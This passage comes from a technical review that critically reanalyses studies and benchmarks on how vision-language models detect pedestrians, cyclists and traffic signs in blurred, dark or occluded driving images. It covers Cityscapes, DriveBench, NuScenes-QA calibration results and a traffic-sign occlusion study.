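Resizing and cropping may matter too. The standard CLIP software scales the shorter side of an image to 224 pixels, which shrinks a Cityscapes pedestrian 28 pixels wide and 96 high to about 6 by 21. It then keeps only the central square. Because a Cityscapes image is twice as wide as it is high, this removes the left and right quarters, where much of the pavement is. If Cheng and Li used the software unchanged, it cropped some pedestrians out of the images before the network processed them.

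The contrastive models also miss classes for an arithmetical reason. Cheng and Li take only the K classes that match the image best, so if the street contains more than K classes, the list must omit some, however well the model recognises them.

The published rates suggest that the street often contained more classes than the list could hold. On clean images, an average of 10% of the classes SigLIP lists are hallucinated, yet 92% of the lists lack a critical class. Suppose that K was 5 and that both rates come from the same lists. If a street has five classes or fewer and the list misses one, at least one of the five listed classes must be wrong, which is 20% of the list. Since the average is only 10%, this can have happened in at most 50% of the images. The remaining lists that lack a critical class, at least 42% of the total, must come from streets with more than five classes. With K =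 3, the street had more classes than the list could hold in at least 62% of the images.

A fixed list length could also explain why, surprisingly, both contrastive models omit less under occlusion. A black rectangle can cover the cars and lower the match for "car", which moves "pedestrian" or "traffic sign" up into the list without making either easier to recognise. The tables contain no rankings, so this explanation is untested.

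### About fifty images

The results tables don't give the number of images, but the rates suggest there were 50. The tables contain 70 rates that are simple shares of the images: 30 for omission, 30 for safety judgements, and 10 for how often Qwen2-VL gave a readable safety decision. All but one are multiples of 0.02, the share that one image in 50 represents. The exception, 0.89 for SigLIP's safety judgements at medium blur, may be a typing error. With several hundred images, about half of the rates would end in an odd digit.

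The experiment's sample is small for Cityscapes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019), an earlier test of segmentation networks under graded corruptions, used the 500-image Cityscapes validation set.

Qwen2-VL's rise from 72% to 86% under the strongest blur is a rise from 36 to 43 of the 50 images. If the two rates came from separate samples, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. Cheng and Li used the same streets for both rates, so the right test counts the images whose result changed. If seven changed for the worse and none for the better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If nine changed for the worse and two for the better, it would do so 6.5% of the time. Readers can't tell which case applies from the published rates, which would be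 the same in both.

Qwen2-VL's rise of seven images under blur may well be real, because its omission rate increases with each of the three blur levels. But two of the falls are just as large. CLIP goes from 47 images with an omission to 40 under the mildest occlusion, and SigLIP goes from 46 to 39 under the heaviest. A difference of seven images therefore can't prove that blur makes Qwen2-VL omit critical classes, because it would equally prove that a black rectangle helps CLIP and SigLIP find them. With 27 comparisons, one or two should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

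The evidence for Qwen2-VL's better result in medium darkness is even weaker, a net change of five images. Even if those were the only images that changed, chance would produce such a one-sided split about 6% of the time.

### Hallucinations rise with blur and fall with occlusion

The hallucination rate, the average share of named objects that are absent, behaves more regularly. Averaged over the three levels of each corruption, it is:

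| Model | Clean | Darkness | Blur | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 17% | 21% | 22% | 11% |
| SigLIP | 10% | 13% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 12% | 12% | 16% | 8% |

All three models perform worst under blur and best under occlusion. Cheng and Li interpret SigLIP's low hallucination rate under occlusion as resistance to inventing implausible objects, but SigLIP doesn't generate anything, and CLIP's rate also falls. In a list of fixed length, fewer wrong classes means more correct ones, so the drops in hallucinations and omissions largely reflect the same change.

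Qwen2-VL writes free-form descriptions, and under occlusion its omissions rise while its hallucinations fall. This would happen if it named fewer objects when part of the street was hidden. The number of objects per description would show whether it did, but the tables don't include that number.

### What the safety rate measures

The safety misinterpretation rate is the share of images for which Cheng and Li count the model's safety judgement as wrong. The last column shows how often Qwen2-VL gave a decision that their program could read as one of two options.

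| Condition | CLIP | SigLIP | Qwen2-VL | Readable decisions, Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58% | 80% | 100% | 4% |
| Darkness 1 | 60% | 80% | 100% | 2% |
| Darkness 2 | 68% | 76% | 98% | 14% |
| Darkness 3 | 78% | 74% | 100% | 10% |
| Blur 1 | 52% | 82% | 100% | 10% |
| Blur 2 | 24% | 89% | 100% | 16% |
| Blur 3 | 36% | 88% | 100% | 16% |
| Occlusion 1 | 46% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Occlusion 2 | 42% | 88% | 98% | 20% |
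| Occlusion 3 | 32% | 88% | 98% | 22% |

The error rate on clear images is 100%, but the last column shows that only two of the 50 images produced a readable decision. The other 48 answers count as errors. Cheng and Li acknowledge that ambiguous and uncertain answers cause most of the effect, and they argue that a vehicle needs a decision it can act on. That is a fair requirement for a driving system, but the rate is close to useless as a measure of whether the model understood the street, because it counts "uncertain" the same as a confident wrong answer.

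Across all ten conditions, the model gave 60 readable answers, of which at most three can have been counted as correct. Coin flips would get about 30 right. A result this far below chance suggests that the model's answers differ systematically from the answer key. For instance, the key may mark any street with pedestrians as unsafe, while the model may classify the same street as safe to drive through with care.

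Darkness raises CLIP's error rate and lowers SigLIP's, while blur and occlusion lower CLIP's and raise SigLIP's. The damage probably pushes each model towards one of the two verdicts, which helps only if that verdict is usually right. This is more likely than CLIP judging safety best when the image is blurred. In signal detection theory, such a push is a shift in the criterion. The table does not show what happens to sensitivity.

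Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, provides an independent check on CLIP. Richards took 2,000 images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and compared each with six hazard texts, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", and five harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". If the best hazard text matches better than the best harmless text, the verdict is "hazardous". Richards then degraded the images at five strengths and counted how the verdicts changed:

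| Corruption | Hazardous to harmless | Harmless to hazardous | Best hazard text unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% | 30.6% |
| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% | 93.6% |
| Occlusion | 2.5% | 15.3% | 90.2% |

Blur and darkness mostly suppress hazard verdicts, while occlusion mostly adds them. If "unsafe" is the right answer for most Cityscapes streets, that would explain why CLIP's errors in Cheng and Li's study rise in darkness and fall under occlusion. Blur should raise them too, but they drop from 58% to as little as 24%. The two studies use different images and may phrase their texts differently, and the wording alone could change the result of a close comparison. Richards's figures also measure changes in verdicts, not errors, because the study has no labels showing which verdicts are right.

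The last column is more directly relevant to recognition. The best-matching hazard text changes in about 69% of the images under motion blur, compared with only about 6% in low light. For example, the match may change from "a cyclist in the lane" to "road debris on the street". Cheng and Li's CLIP results show a weaker form of the same contrast, with omission staying at 94% at every level of darkness and rising slightly higher under blur.

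### The only visible yes/no answers

The results tables don't break down presence answers by class, so they don't show how often Qwen2-VL denied that a pedestrian was present, or whether recognition declined more for signs than for people. The only yes/no answers shown are from the GPT-family model that confirmed a traffic sign in all ten versions of one intersection, and that model is not in the results tables.

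Its other seven answers don't change either. It reports a bicycle, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and no car, truck, bus or motorcycle. A model guessing from what streets usually contain would be unlikely to report no cars, so the answers are probably based on the image.

The descriptions mention poor visibility in the dark versions, the loss of sharpness in the blurred ones, and the black area and its position in the occluded ones. All ten still include pedestrians and cyclists. The heaviest occlusion blocks the centre of the view but leaves several people visible on the right.

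The proprietary model in this example recognised the pedestrians at every level of blur and darkness. Its safety decision changed only once, from "NO" to "UNCERTAIN" when a rectangle covered the middle of the road, and "UNCERTAIN" is arguably the best answer available there. Cheng and Li present the example as evidence that the failures extend to a proprietary model, but it is closer to evidence of the opposite. It doesn't establish that the model is robust either, because it is a single scene with several road users who are close to the car and visible throughout. A lone pedestrian 40 m away would be a harder test.

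### Segmentation quality and the VLM's answers

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score for one class is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels correctly given the class / all pixels that have the class in the labels or in the output

Two equal-sized areas that overlap by half have an IoU of 33%, because the overlap is half the size of one area and the union is one and a half times its size. Mean IoU is the average IoU over the 19 Cityscapes classes.

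For the segmentation network DeepLabV3+, Cheng and Li print all 19 scores under the labels c1 to c19. If the columns follow the standard Cityscapes order, the clean images and the strongest level of each corruption give these values:

| Class | Clean | Darkness 3 | Blur 3 | Occlusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 82 | 84 | 76 |
| Person | 78 | 38 | 46 | 50 |
| Rider | 51 | 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Bicycle | 79 | 18 | 49 | 44 |
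| Traffic sign | 74 | 14 | 33 | 53 |
| Bus | 88 | 0 | 47 | 31 |
| Mean of all 19 | 77 | 26 | 43 | 41 |

Darkness lowers scores by far the most. Riders score almost zero in the dark and under strong blur. Cheng and Li say that safety-critical classes deteriorate disproportionately and that several come close to zero under severe darkness and occlusion. This is true of riders in the dark, but pedestrians keep about half of their clean score in the strongest darkness, while the average class keeps a third. Under the heaviest occlusion, persons, signs, bicycles and riders all hold up about as well as the average class or better. The classes that collapse are trucks, which score 8, and trains, which score 0.

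The scores for the other two networks, SegFormer and DeepLabV3+, need more caution because they probably contain a copying error. The networks have different architectures, yet their mean IoU is identical to two decimals in five of the nine degraded conditions: the strongest darkness, the strongest blur and all three levels of occlusion. SegFormer also scores 0.66 on clean images and 0.67 in medium darkness, but only 0.26 in the strongest darkness.

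Cheng and Li's copy of SegFormer scores low even on clean images. *SegFormer* (2021), the paper that introduced the network, reports 82.4 for a large version on clean Cityscapes images and 69.1 under motion blur, which is still higher than Cheng and Li's clean score. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (2024) reports 76.4 for a small version.

Cheng and Li then compare the two kinds of system. They report a moderate negative correlation between mean IoU and omission, meaning that VLMs leave out more when segmentation gets worse. The ten conditions in their tables are enough to compute the correlations:

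| Omission rate of | With DeepLabV3+ | With SegFormer | With Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| SigLIP | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2-VL | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.56 |

Only Qwen2-VL shows a correlation in the reported direction, and its size depends on the segmentation network. With ten data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Two of SigLIP's correlations do, but with the opposite sign, meaning that it omits less as segmentation gets worse.

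They also conclude that mild damage to segmentation can hide severe damage to the VLM's output, but their results at the mildest level of each corruption show little sign of this. DeepLabV3+ loses between 4 and 11 points at that level, while no model's omission rate rises by more than 4 points, or two images. The largest rise in any of the three error rates is 7 points, in SigLIP's hallucinations under blur. The VLMs' outputs were already about as poor on the uncorrupted images.

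A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that the VLM never receives the segmentation output, although Cheng and Li describe segmentation as the "upstream" perception whose degradation harms the VLM. Both systems process the same damaged image separately, so the study can show that they respond differently to it, but not how an error in one passes to the other.

IoU and a presence answer measure different abilities, so a weak link between them is not surprising. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *TAG* with SAM3, a segmentation model that takes class names as text. In one image, SAM3 outlined a cushion with 93.2% overlap but labelled it a pillow. When they kept all of SAM3's outlines and corrected only the class names, its mean IoU on a general scene dataset rose by 47.2 points. A rider score of 1 may likewise mean that DeepLabV3+ missed the cyclists or that it found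 them but labelled them as persons, which are very different errors for a driver. A fairer comparison would check whether the network marked any person or rider where one stood, and compare that with the VLM's yes or no.

The same work offers indirect evidence that presence answers have improved since Qwen2-VL. Zhu and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model from the same family, which classes each training image contained, and used its answers to train a small add-on for SAM3. Mean IoU rose by 16.8 points, compared with 20.8 when people supplied the labels. Answers that left out a critical class in most images would make poor training labels. The result does not cover blur or darkness.

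Qwen2-VL was already an older generation when Cheng and Li's study came out, and the Qwen team has since released a model built for driving, *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026). The Cityscapes experiment has no known replication, with newer models or the original ones. Cheng and Li used publicly available implementations, and running the three prompts on all 500 validation images would cut the standard error of each rate to about a third of its current value.

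## Driving question benchmarks with corrupted camera images

Cheng and Li asked directly about pedestrians and signs, but probably used only 50 images. Other researchers corrupt images from driving datasets and score the answers to hundreds of varied questions, such as which way a vehicle is moving or what the car should do next. Their benchmarks cover more models and more kinds of image damage. However, few of the questions are about whether a pedestrian, cyclist or sign is present, and the overall scores don't separate those from the rest.

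### What DriveBench asks

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about nuScenes images, which six cameras around a car recorded on streets in Boston and Singapore. They tested 12 VLMs on clear images, 15 types of corrupted image, and completely black images as a text-only control.

DriveBench has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions, but it covers only 200 moments of driving, each captured by six cameras, with 16 versions of each image. According to the supplement by Xie and colleagues, the main results use 1,261 questions. GPT-4 wrote the other 19,237 by adapting the originals to the corruptions. Of the 1,261 questions, 600 are about what the car should do, 400 are "perception" questions, 200 are about the car's own steering and speed, and 61 are about what will happen next.

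Half of the perception questions are multiple-choice and ask whether an object, identified by camera and coordinates, is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Since the model is told where the object is, a correct answer doesn't show that the model detected it. The other half ask which objects in the scene are important, which is close to asking for a free description. None of the questions ask whether a pedestrian, cyclist or sign is present. Xie and colleagues also removed confusing cases, including some in which one object hides another, so their "lens obstacle" results apply to a dirty lens and not to a pedestrian hidden by a vehicle.

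### Little to lose in the dark

Xie and colleagues report the following accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions:

| Model | Clear | No image | Dark | Motion blur | Lens obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (15 questions each) | 93.3% | – | 53.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 63.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
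| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5% | 23.5% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 42.5% | 53.5% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 33.0% | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 19.0% | 50.5% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DriveLM | 40.0% | 23.0% | 45.0% | 42.0% | 40.5% |
| Dolphins | 7.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% |

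Most models seem unaffected by all three corruptions because they gain little even from clear images, not because they are robust. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time and scored exactly 50%, so "going ahead" must be the right answer to half of the questions. The best model on clear images got only 20 more questions right than this constant answer. Xie and colleagues use random guessing among three options, or about 33%, as their baseline, which makes the models look much better than they are.

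The human results confirm that the corruptions remove useful information. People answered 14 of 15 questions correctly on clear images and 8 of 15 on dark ones. With so few questions, the 95% interval for human accuracy on dark images runs from about 30% to 75%, so the results don't show that GPT-4o is more accurate than people on these images.

Accuracy falls sharply for two models. Phi-3 loses more than 21 points in the dark but nothing under blur, and LLaVA-NeXT loses about 13 points both in the dark and with a dirty lens. These drops leave both models below the 50% that a constant answer would get. They may have used the image and misread it once it was damaged, or they may have stopped choosing any of the three options, but accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

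### How a model answers without an image

Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs often do about as well without an image as with one. On the multiple-choice perception questions, six of the twelve models score within 3 points of their clear-image result when given no image, while the other six lose between 17 and 37 points.

GPT-4o's score of 59.5% without an image is harder to explain than LLaVA-1.5's 50%, because it is higher than any constant answer would score. The coordinates in the question probably help. An object in the middle of the front camera's view is likely to be a vehicle driving ahead on the same road, while one at the edge may be turning. Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's answers without images and found that they varied with the camera and position named in the question. Relying on these cues is a fairly sensible language prior, but it would give the same answer whether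 the street was bright or dark.

Such priors raise scores more when the answers are unbalanced. In DriveLM's validation set, the car is going straight in 628 of 799 answers about its own behaviour, or 78.6%. Xie and colleagues also trained a model, DriveLM-Agent, on this kind of data and reported the results in the supplement. On the original multiple-choice perception questions, where "going ahead" is again by far the most common answer, it scored 95.6% with images and 90.7% when they replaced all its visual features with zeros. On the more balanced DriveBench questions, the DriveLM model scored 40%.

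The 78.6% imbalance matters less for the questions about the car's behaviour, because they ask for speed as well as steering and "straight" is only half an answer. DriveLM-Agent's score on those questions fell from 58.8% to 35.9% without visual features. The imbalance had most of its effect on the perception questions, where "going ahead" is a complete answer.

Scores also depend on how the experimenter removes the image. DriveLM-Agent scored 64.9% on the original perception questions with black images, 26 points lower than with zeroed features. A black image is itself an unusual input, so some of the large losses in the table may be reactions to it. Others may be refusals. Qwen2-VL-72B's 23.5% is well below random guessing, which suggests that it often declined to choose. Declining is the best response to a black image, but the scoring treats it as an error and gives credit for lucky guesses.

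### What the GPT score rewards

For open questions, Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, which received only text, score each answer from 0 to 100. For the question about important objects, the grading instructions assign 40 points to predicted actions and motions, 30 to driving context and situational awareness, and 30 to clarity, conciseness and grammar. They assign no points specifically for naming the right objects.

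Here are the resulting scores for five of the models:

| Model | Clear | No image | Dark | Motion blur | Lens obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 22.1 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 24.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.1 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3 | 32.6 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.3 | 23.5 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.7 |

Qwen2-VL-7B's score for listing the important objects more than doubles when it can't see any of them. The score is therefore almost useless for measuring recognition, and the 5 or 6 points that Qwen2-VL-72B loses in the dark and under blur are weak evidence about recognition in those conditions. The table may also contain a copying error, since the last two models have identical scores to two decimals on clear images, in the dark and with a lens obstacle.

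One example shows that a missed cyclist may not be apparent from the score. The reference answer for a scene with simulated water on the lens lists several cars, a red light and a cyclist in front of the car. GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT all left out the cyclist. The last two mentioned pedestrians, although Xie and colleagues say that none were visible. The grader gave the three answers 60, 60 and 58 points.

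In a second scene, some of the camera images are missing. GPT-4o reported only visible objects. LLaVA-NeXT listed a stop sign and a traffic light, and also reported things that the remaining images don't show. GPT-4o again scored 60 and LLaVA-NeXT 58, and the two points LLaVA-NeXT lost were for grammar. Each item's marks are the same in both scenes, which suggests that the grader gives stock marks or that one set was copied by mistake.

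A model can even score higher when it guesses without the image. One question asked how the car should respond to an object behind it and to the left, and the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, recommended stopping and got 43 points. Without it, the model guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and got 77. Giving the grader more information helps somewhat. In another example, the score for a wrong answer fell from 86 to 65 when the grader also received the question, and to 60 with a description of the object.

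### Whether models mention the damage

A model that reports a dark or blurred image gives the driving system a reason to slow down. Xie and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they mentioned the corruption in the multiple-choice perception questions and measured how much accuracy changed:

| Model | Dark | Motion blur | Lens obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13.0 | −7.0 | −3.8 |
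| Qwen2-VL-7B | −8.0 | −8.5 | −5.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −20.6 | −24.9 | −31.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

Accuracy fell partly because the models began to reply that they couldn't determine how the object was moving. In the second test, Xie and colleagues asked the models to identify the corruption. LLaVA-1.5-13B did so correctly for about 80% of the images with motion or zoom blur, and GPT-4o for only 34%. LLaVA-1.5 often recognised blur but answered that the object was "going ahead" regardless.

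Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs have some awareness of corruption but acknowledge it only when asked. They also use this awareness to choose a program that restores the image. The first test is weaker evidence of awareness than the second, because a model told that it is looking at a snowy scene may become cautious in response to the word "snowy" rather than to the image. Mentioning snow in a question about a clear image would separate the two explanations.

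The type of question probably also affects whether a model mentions image corruption. The GPT-family model in Cheng and Li's example mentioned darkness, blur and the black rectangle unprompted, but it was describing the whole scene. There is little reason to comment on image quality when answering a multiple-choice question about one vehicle.

A model can also use the image corruption without mentioning it. In one DriveBench example, GPT-4o answered that the car was driving fast, an answer Xie and colleagues attribute to the motion blur. The grader gave it 100 points because it matched the reference answer. But a program had added the blur after the image was taken, so the blur contained no information about the car's speed.

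### Newer models on four sets of questions

The models in DriveBench are now old. Mammen and colleagues tested five newer or smaller models, none with more than 10 billion parameters. They added glare, fog, motion blur and dirt on the lens to the images, but did not test darkness.

The largest differences are between datasets. DrivingVQA consists of multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, which often require knowing the rules of the road as well as reading the scene. On 1,000 of these questions, no model's accuracy changes by more than 2.2 points under any corruption. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, goes from 55.8% to 55.3% under motion blur. The questions have two to four options, and all the models score between 44% and 57%. There is no text-only control, so this stability could mean either that the models are robust to the corruption or that their answers depend little on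 the image.

NuScenes-QA depends more on the image. Its questions ask whether certain objects exist, how many there are, what they are, what state they are in and how they compare. Mammen and colleagues used 1,117 of them, let the models answer in their own words and had GPT-4 judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Clear | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
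|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

Qwen3.5-9B answers about 141 fewer questions correctly under glare than on clear images, but only about 7 fewer under motion blur. Alpamayo has the best score in every condition except lens occlusion, but it also loses the most to blur and lens occlusion, about 6 points each. DriveFusionQA, another model trained for driving, improves slightly under every corruption. These gains may be due to chance. The largest is 27 questions, and all four are measured against the same clear-image score, so they would all appear if that score happened to be low.

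Existence questions matter most here because some of them can concern pedestrians or cyclists, but Mammen and colleagues don't score them separately. If these questions made up a fifth of the set and accuracy on them fell by 10 points, the overall score would fall by only 2 points, and a small gain in counting or comparing objects could cancel that drop. Existence questions also have yes/no answers, so a change in a model's bias towards answering yes could raise or lower accuracy without any change in recognition.

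The results don't show how accuracy depends on severity either, because Mammen and colleagues draw the strength of each corruption at random for every image. Their glare, for example, is a bright spot of random size and intensity. If added to a nuScenes image at its original size of 1,600 × 900 pixels, with surroundings at 40% brightness, it would turn between 5% and 36% of the image completely white. The same average accuracy could come from a small drop on all images or a steep drop on the most heavily corrupted ones.

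The other two datasets provide little evidence about recognition. STRIDE-QA's questions are about distances and directions, and no model answers more than 20% of them correctly under any condition. Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, so each answer changes a model's accuracy by 2 percentage points.

### Confidence under corruption

A driving system could tolerate some wrong answers if it knew which ones to distrust. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which the experimenter sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence:

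ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 40% of them right, its ECE is 50%.

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence does not help identify its errors. If it is right half of the time and always reports 50% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% is chance level, and 100% means that every correct answer receives a higher confidence than every wrong one.

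On NuScenes-QA, Mammen and colleagues found these values:

| Model | ECE, clear | ECE, motion blur | ECE, lens occlusion | AUROC, clear | AUROC, motion blur | AUROC, lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5% | 51.9% | 51.2% | 67.0% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7% | 59.5% | 57.1% | 63.5% | 57.8% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.5% | 33.4% | 29.8% | 64.7% | 60.1% | 60.2% |
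| DriveFusionQA-4B | 23.8% | 23.1% | 23.3% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 19.1% | 20.6% | 20.4% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 60.5% |

Under motion blur, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy barely changes, but its AUROC falls from 67.0% to 61.8%. LLaVA-OneVision keeps its accuracy under lens occlusion, but its AUROC falls by 4.5 points. DriveFusionQA becomes slightly more accurate and better calibrated under blur, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers less well. The first two drops are each about two standard errors if the conditions are treated as separate samples, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single result.

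Mammen and colleagues calculate AUROC from a separate uncertainty score called VAUQ, which combines the spread of the model's word probabilities with a measure of how much the answer depends on the most relevant parts of the image. A lower AUROC may therefore mean that VAUQ works less well on damaged images, and a simpler confidence score might behave differently.

The published figures also give a rough estimate of the models' average confidence, which can't exceed accuracy plus ECE and equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin. For Qwen3.5-9B, the sum is 91.6% on clear images and 92.9% under glare, so its average confidence probably stayed near 92% while its accuracy dropped from 42.1% to 29.5%. For Alpamayo, the sum falls from 69.1% to 64.0% under lens occlusion, while accuracy falls by 6.4 points. Its confidence seems to track the drop in accuracy more closely,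 although it is still far too high.

Mammen and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and reporting 50% confidence for every answer would score 25%. On NuScenes-QA, all five models score worse than that in every condition, from 27.2% to 60.1%, so their confidence estimates are poor even on uncorrupted images.

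### Unstructured roads, snow and fog

Mammen and colleagues took their method of corrupting images from the *Unstructured Scene Benchmark* (2026), which Zheng and colleagues published in *Communications in Transportation Research*. The benchmark covers unstructured scenes, such as roads without clear boundaries, which earlier benchmarks mostly left out. For each scene, a model receives six camera views and data on the vehicle's state. Zheng and colleagues apply 20 perturbations of lighting, weather, sensors and visibility, and compare seven open models.

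The benchmark turns six existing questions into multiple-choice questions and short written answers with a fixed template. A language model grades the written answers, partly on whether they are faithful to the image. For the multiple-choice score, experts ranked the tasks by importance, and planning counts most. This weighting is reasonable for comparing driving models, but it makes the total less sensitive to recognition, so a model that misses a cyclist but still chooses "slow down" loses few points. Mammen and colleagues cite the benchmark, along with DriveBench, as showing that VLMs can still give plausible answers when the image is degraded.

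AutoTrust is closer to a test of whether models can tell that an object is present, because it includes yes/no questions and questions about whether objects exist. Its robustness test has 12,096 closed questions about accidents, rain, night, snow, fog, image noise and changes in language. The snow and fog sets are small. The source of the snow images supplies 88 questions, so each is worth more than 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the fog set has 344. The fog images come from Cityscapes, which has no foggy recordings, so the fog must be synthetic.

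GPT-4o generated the questions and answers for these two sources. If it overlooks a pedestrian in the snow and nobody corrects the error, the answer key can be wrong, and a model that finds the pedestrian loses a point. This may favour GPT-4o-mini, a related model. The accuracy score also combines yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so wrongly answering that no pedestrian is present can lower it as much as miscounting parked cars.

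In AutoTrust, the four models built for driving do notably worse on robustness than GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6. But the driving models also get fewer ordinary questions right, so their lower accuracy in snow doesn't show that snow harms them more. Showing that would require measuring how much each model's accuracy drops between similar clear images and snowy ones.

These benchmarks also rely heavily on one dataset, nuScenes, so they don't provide independent evidence about many kinds of street. Nearly three quarters of AutoTrust's questions come from three question sets built on nuScenes. All of DriveBench is also built on it, as is the part of Mammen and colleagues' study in which corruption had the clearest effect.

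## Recognition as a sign is covered or a pedestrian is farther away

DriveBench and similar tests degrade a whole image and then ask about many things in it. A more controlled experiment changes one measured property of one object, such as how much of a sign is visible, and repeats the same question at every step. Psychologists call the curve of responses against that property a psychometric function. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to simple patterns, lowering the contrast step by step and recording how often a model says it can detect the pattern. It defines the threshold as the contrast at which "yes" answers reach 50%, so a model's bias toward answering "yes" would lower the threshold.

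For road objects, two studies come close to such a curve. One covers traffic signs, and the other moves pedestrians and signs farther away.

### Thirty signs behind a rectangle

Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took 30 traffic signs, which they describe as British, and covered part of each with an opaque rectangle, leaving 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% or 10% of the sign visible. In one mode the rectangle is placed at random, and in the other it extends upwards from the lower edge, as if a vehicle in front were hiding the sign. With the uncovered image, which both modes share, this makes 13 images per sign and 390 in all.

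All answers come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in four set-ups. The simplest prompt is a request for a free-form description that ends with a category from a list of 25. The second adds four reasoning steps. The third prescribes three stages: what the sign looks like, what rule it states, and how and where the rule applies. The fourth set-up divides the work among three specialised instances of the model, and the last combines the findings. Three runs of each set-up gave 4,680 answers in total.

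Two GPT-4o judges then compare each answer with a reference description. One gives a quality score from 0 to 10, and the other decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Averaged over all visibility levels, the set-ups compare as follows:

| Set-up | Mean quality score | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Free description | 4.94 | 22.1% |
| Four reasoning steps | 5.33 | 23.4% |
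| Three prescribed stages | 4.72 | 27.9% |
| Three instances | 3.41 | 7.8% |

Prompting for more reasoning helps only slightly, and dividing the work does clear harm.

Noe and colleagues show the mean scores at each level only in a chart and print no accuracy. However, they do print how many answers scored above 7 and how many of those the stricter judge rejected, which is enough to calculate these shares:

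| Visible share | Answers | Quality above 7 | Above 7 and same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 60.3% | 47.2% |
| 80% | 720 | 44.3% | 30.1% |
| 70% | 720 | 39.3% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 720 | 28.5% | 20.7% |
| 30% | 720 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 720 | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 720 | 5.1% | 2.4% |

The share of good answers falls by almost three quarters between 50% and 30% visibility, but even covering a fifth of the image lowers it by 16 points. The small rise at 20% visibility amounts to 12 answers and is probably due to chance.

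Both judges accept GPT-4o's answers for fewer than half of the signs even when these are fully visible. The weak fourth set-up lowers this figure, and the stricter judge is probably too strict. When the first author checked 49 answers by hand, that judge had rejected 17 that the author accepted, and had accepted none that the author rejected. The signs may also be Japanese, in which case a list of British categories would suit them badly at every level of visibility. The example in the paper has the hours "8–20" on its face, and one reference text is an instruction to slow down until the driver could stop immediately. Both details fit Japanese signs better than British ones.

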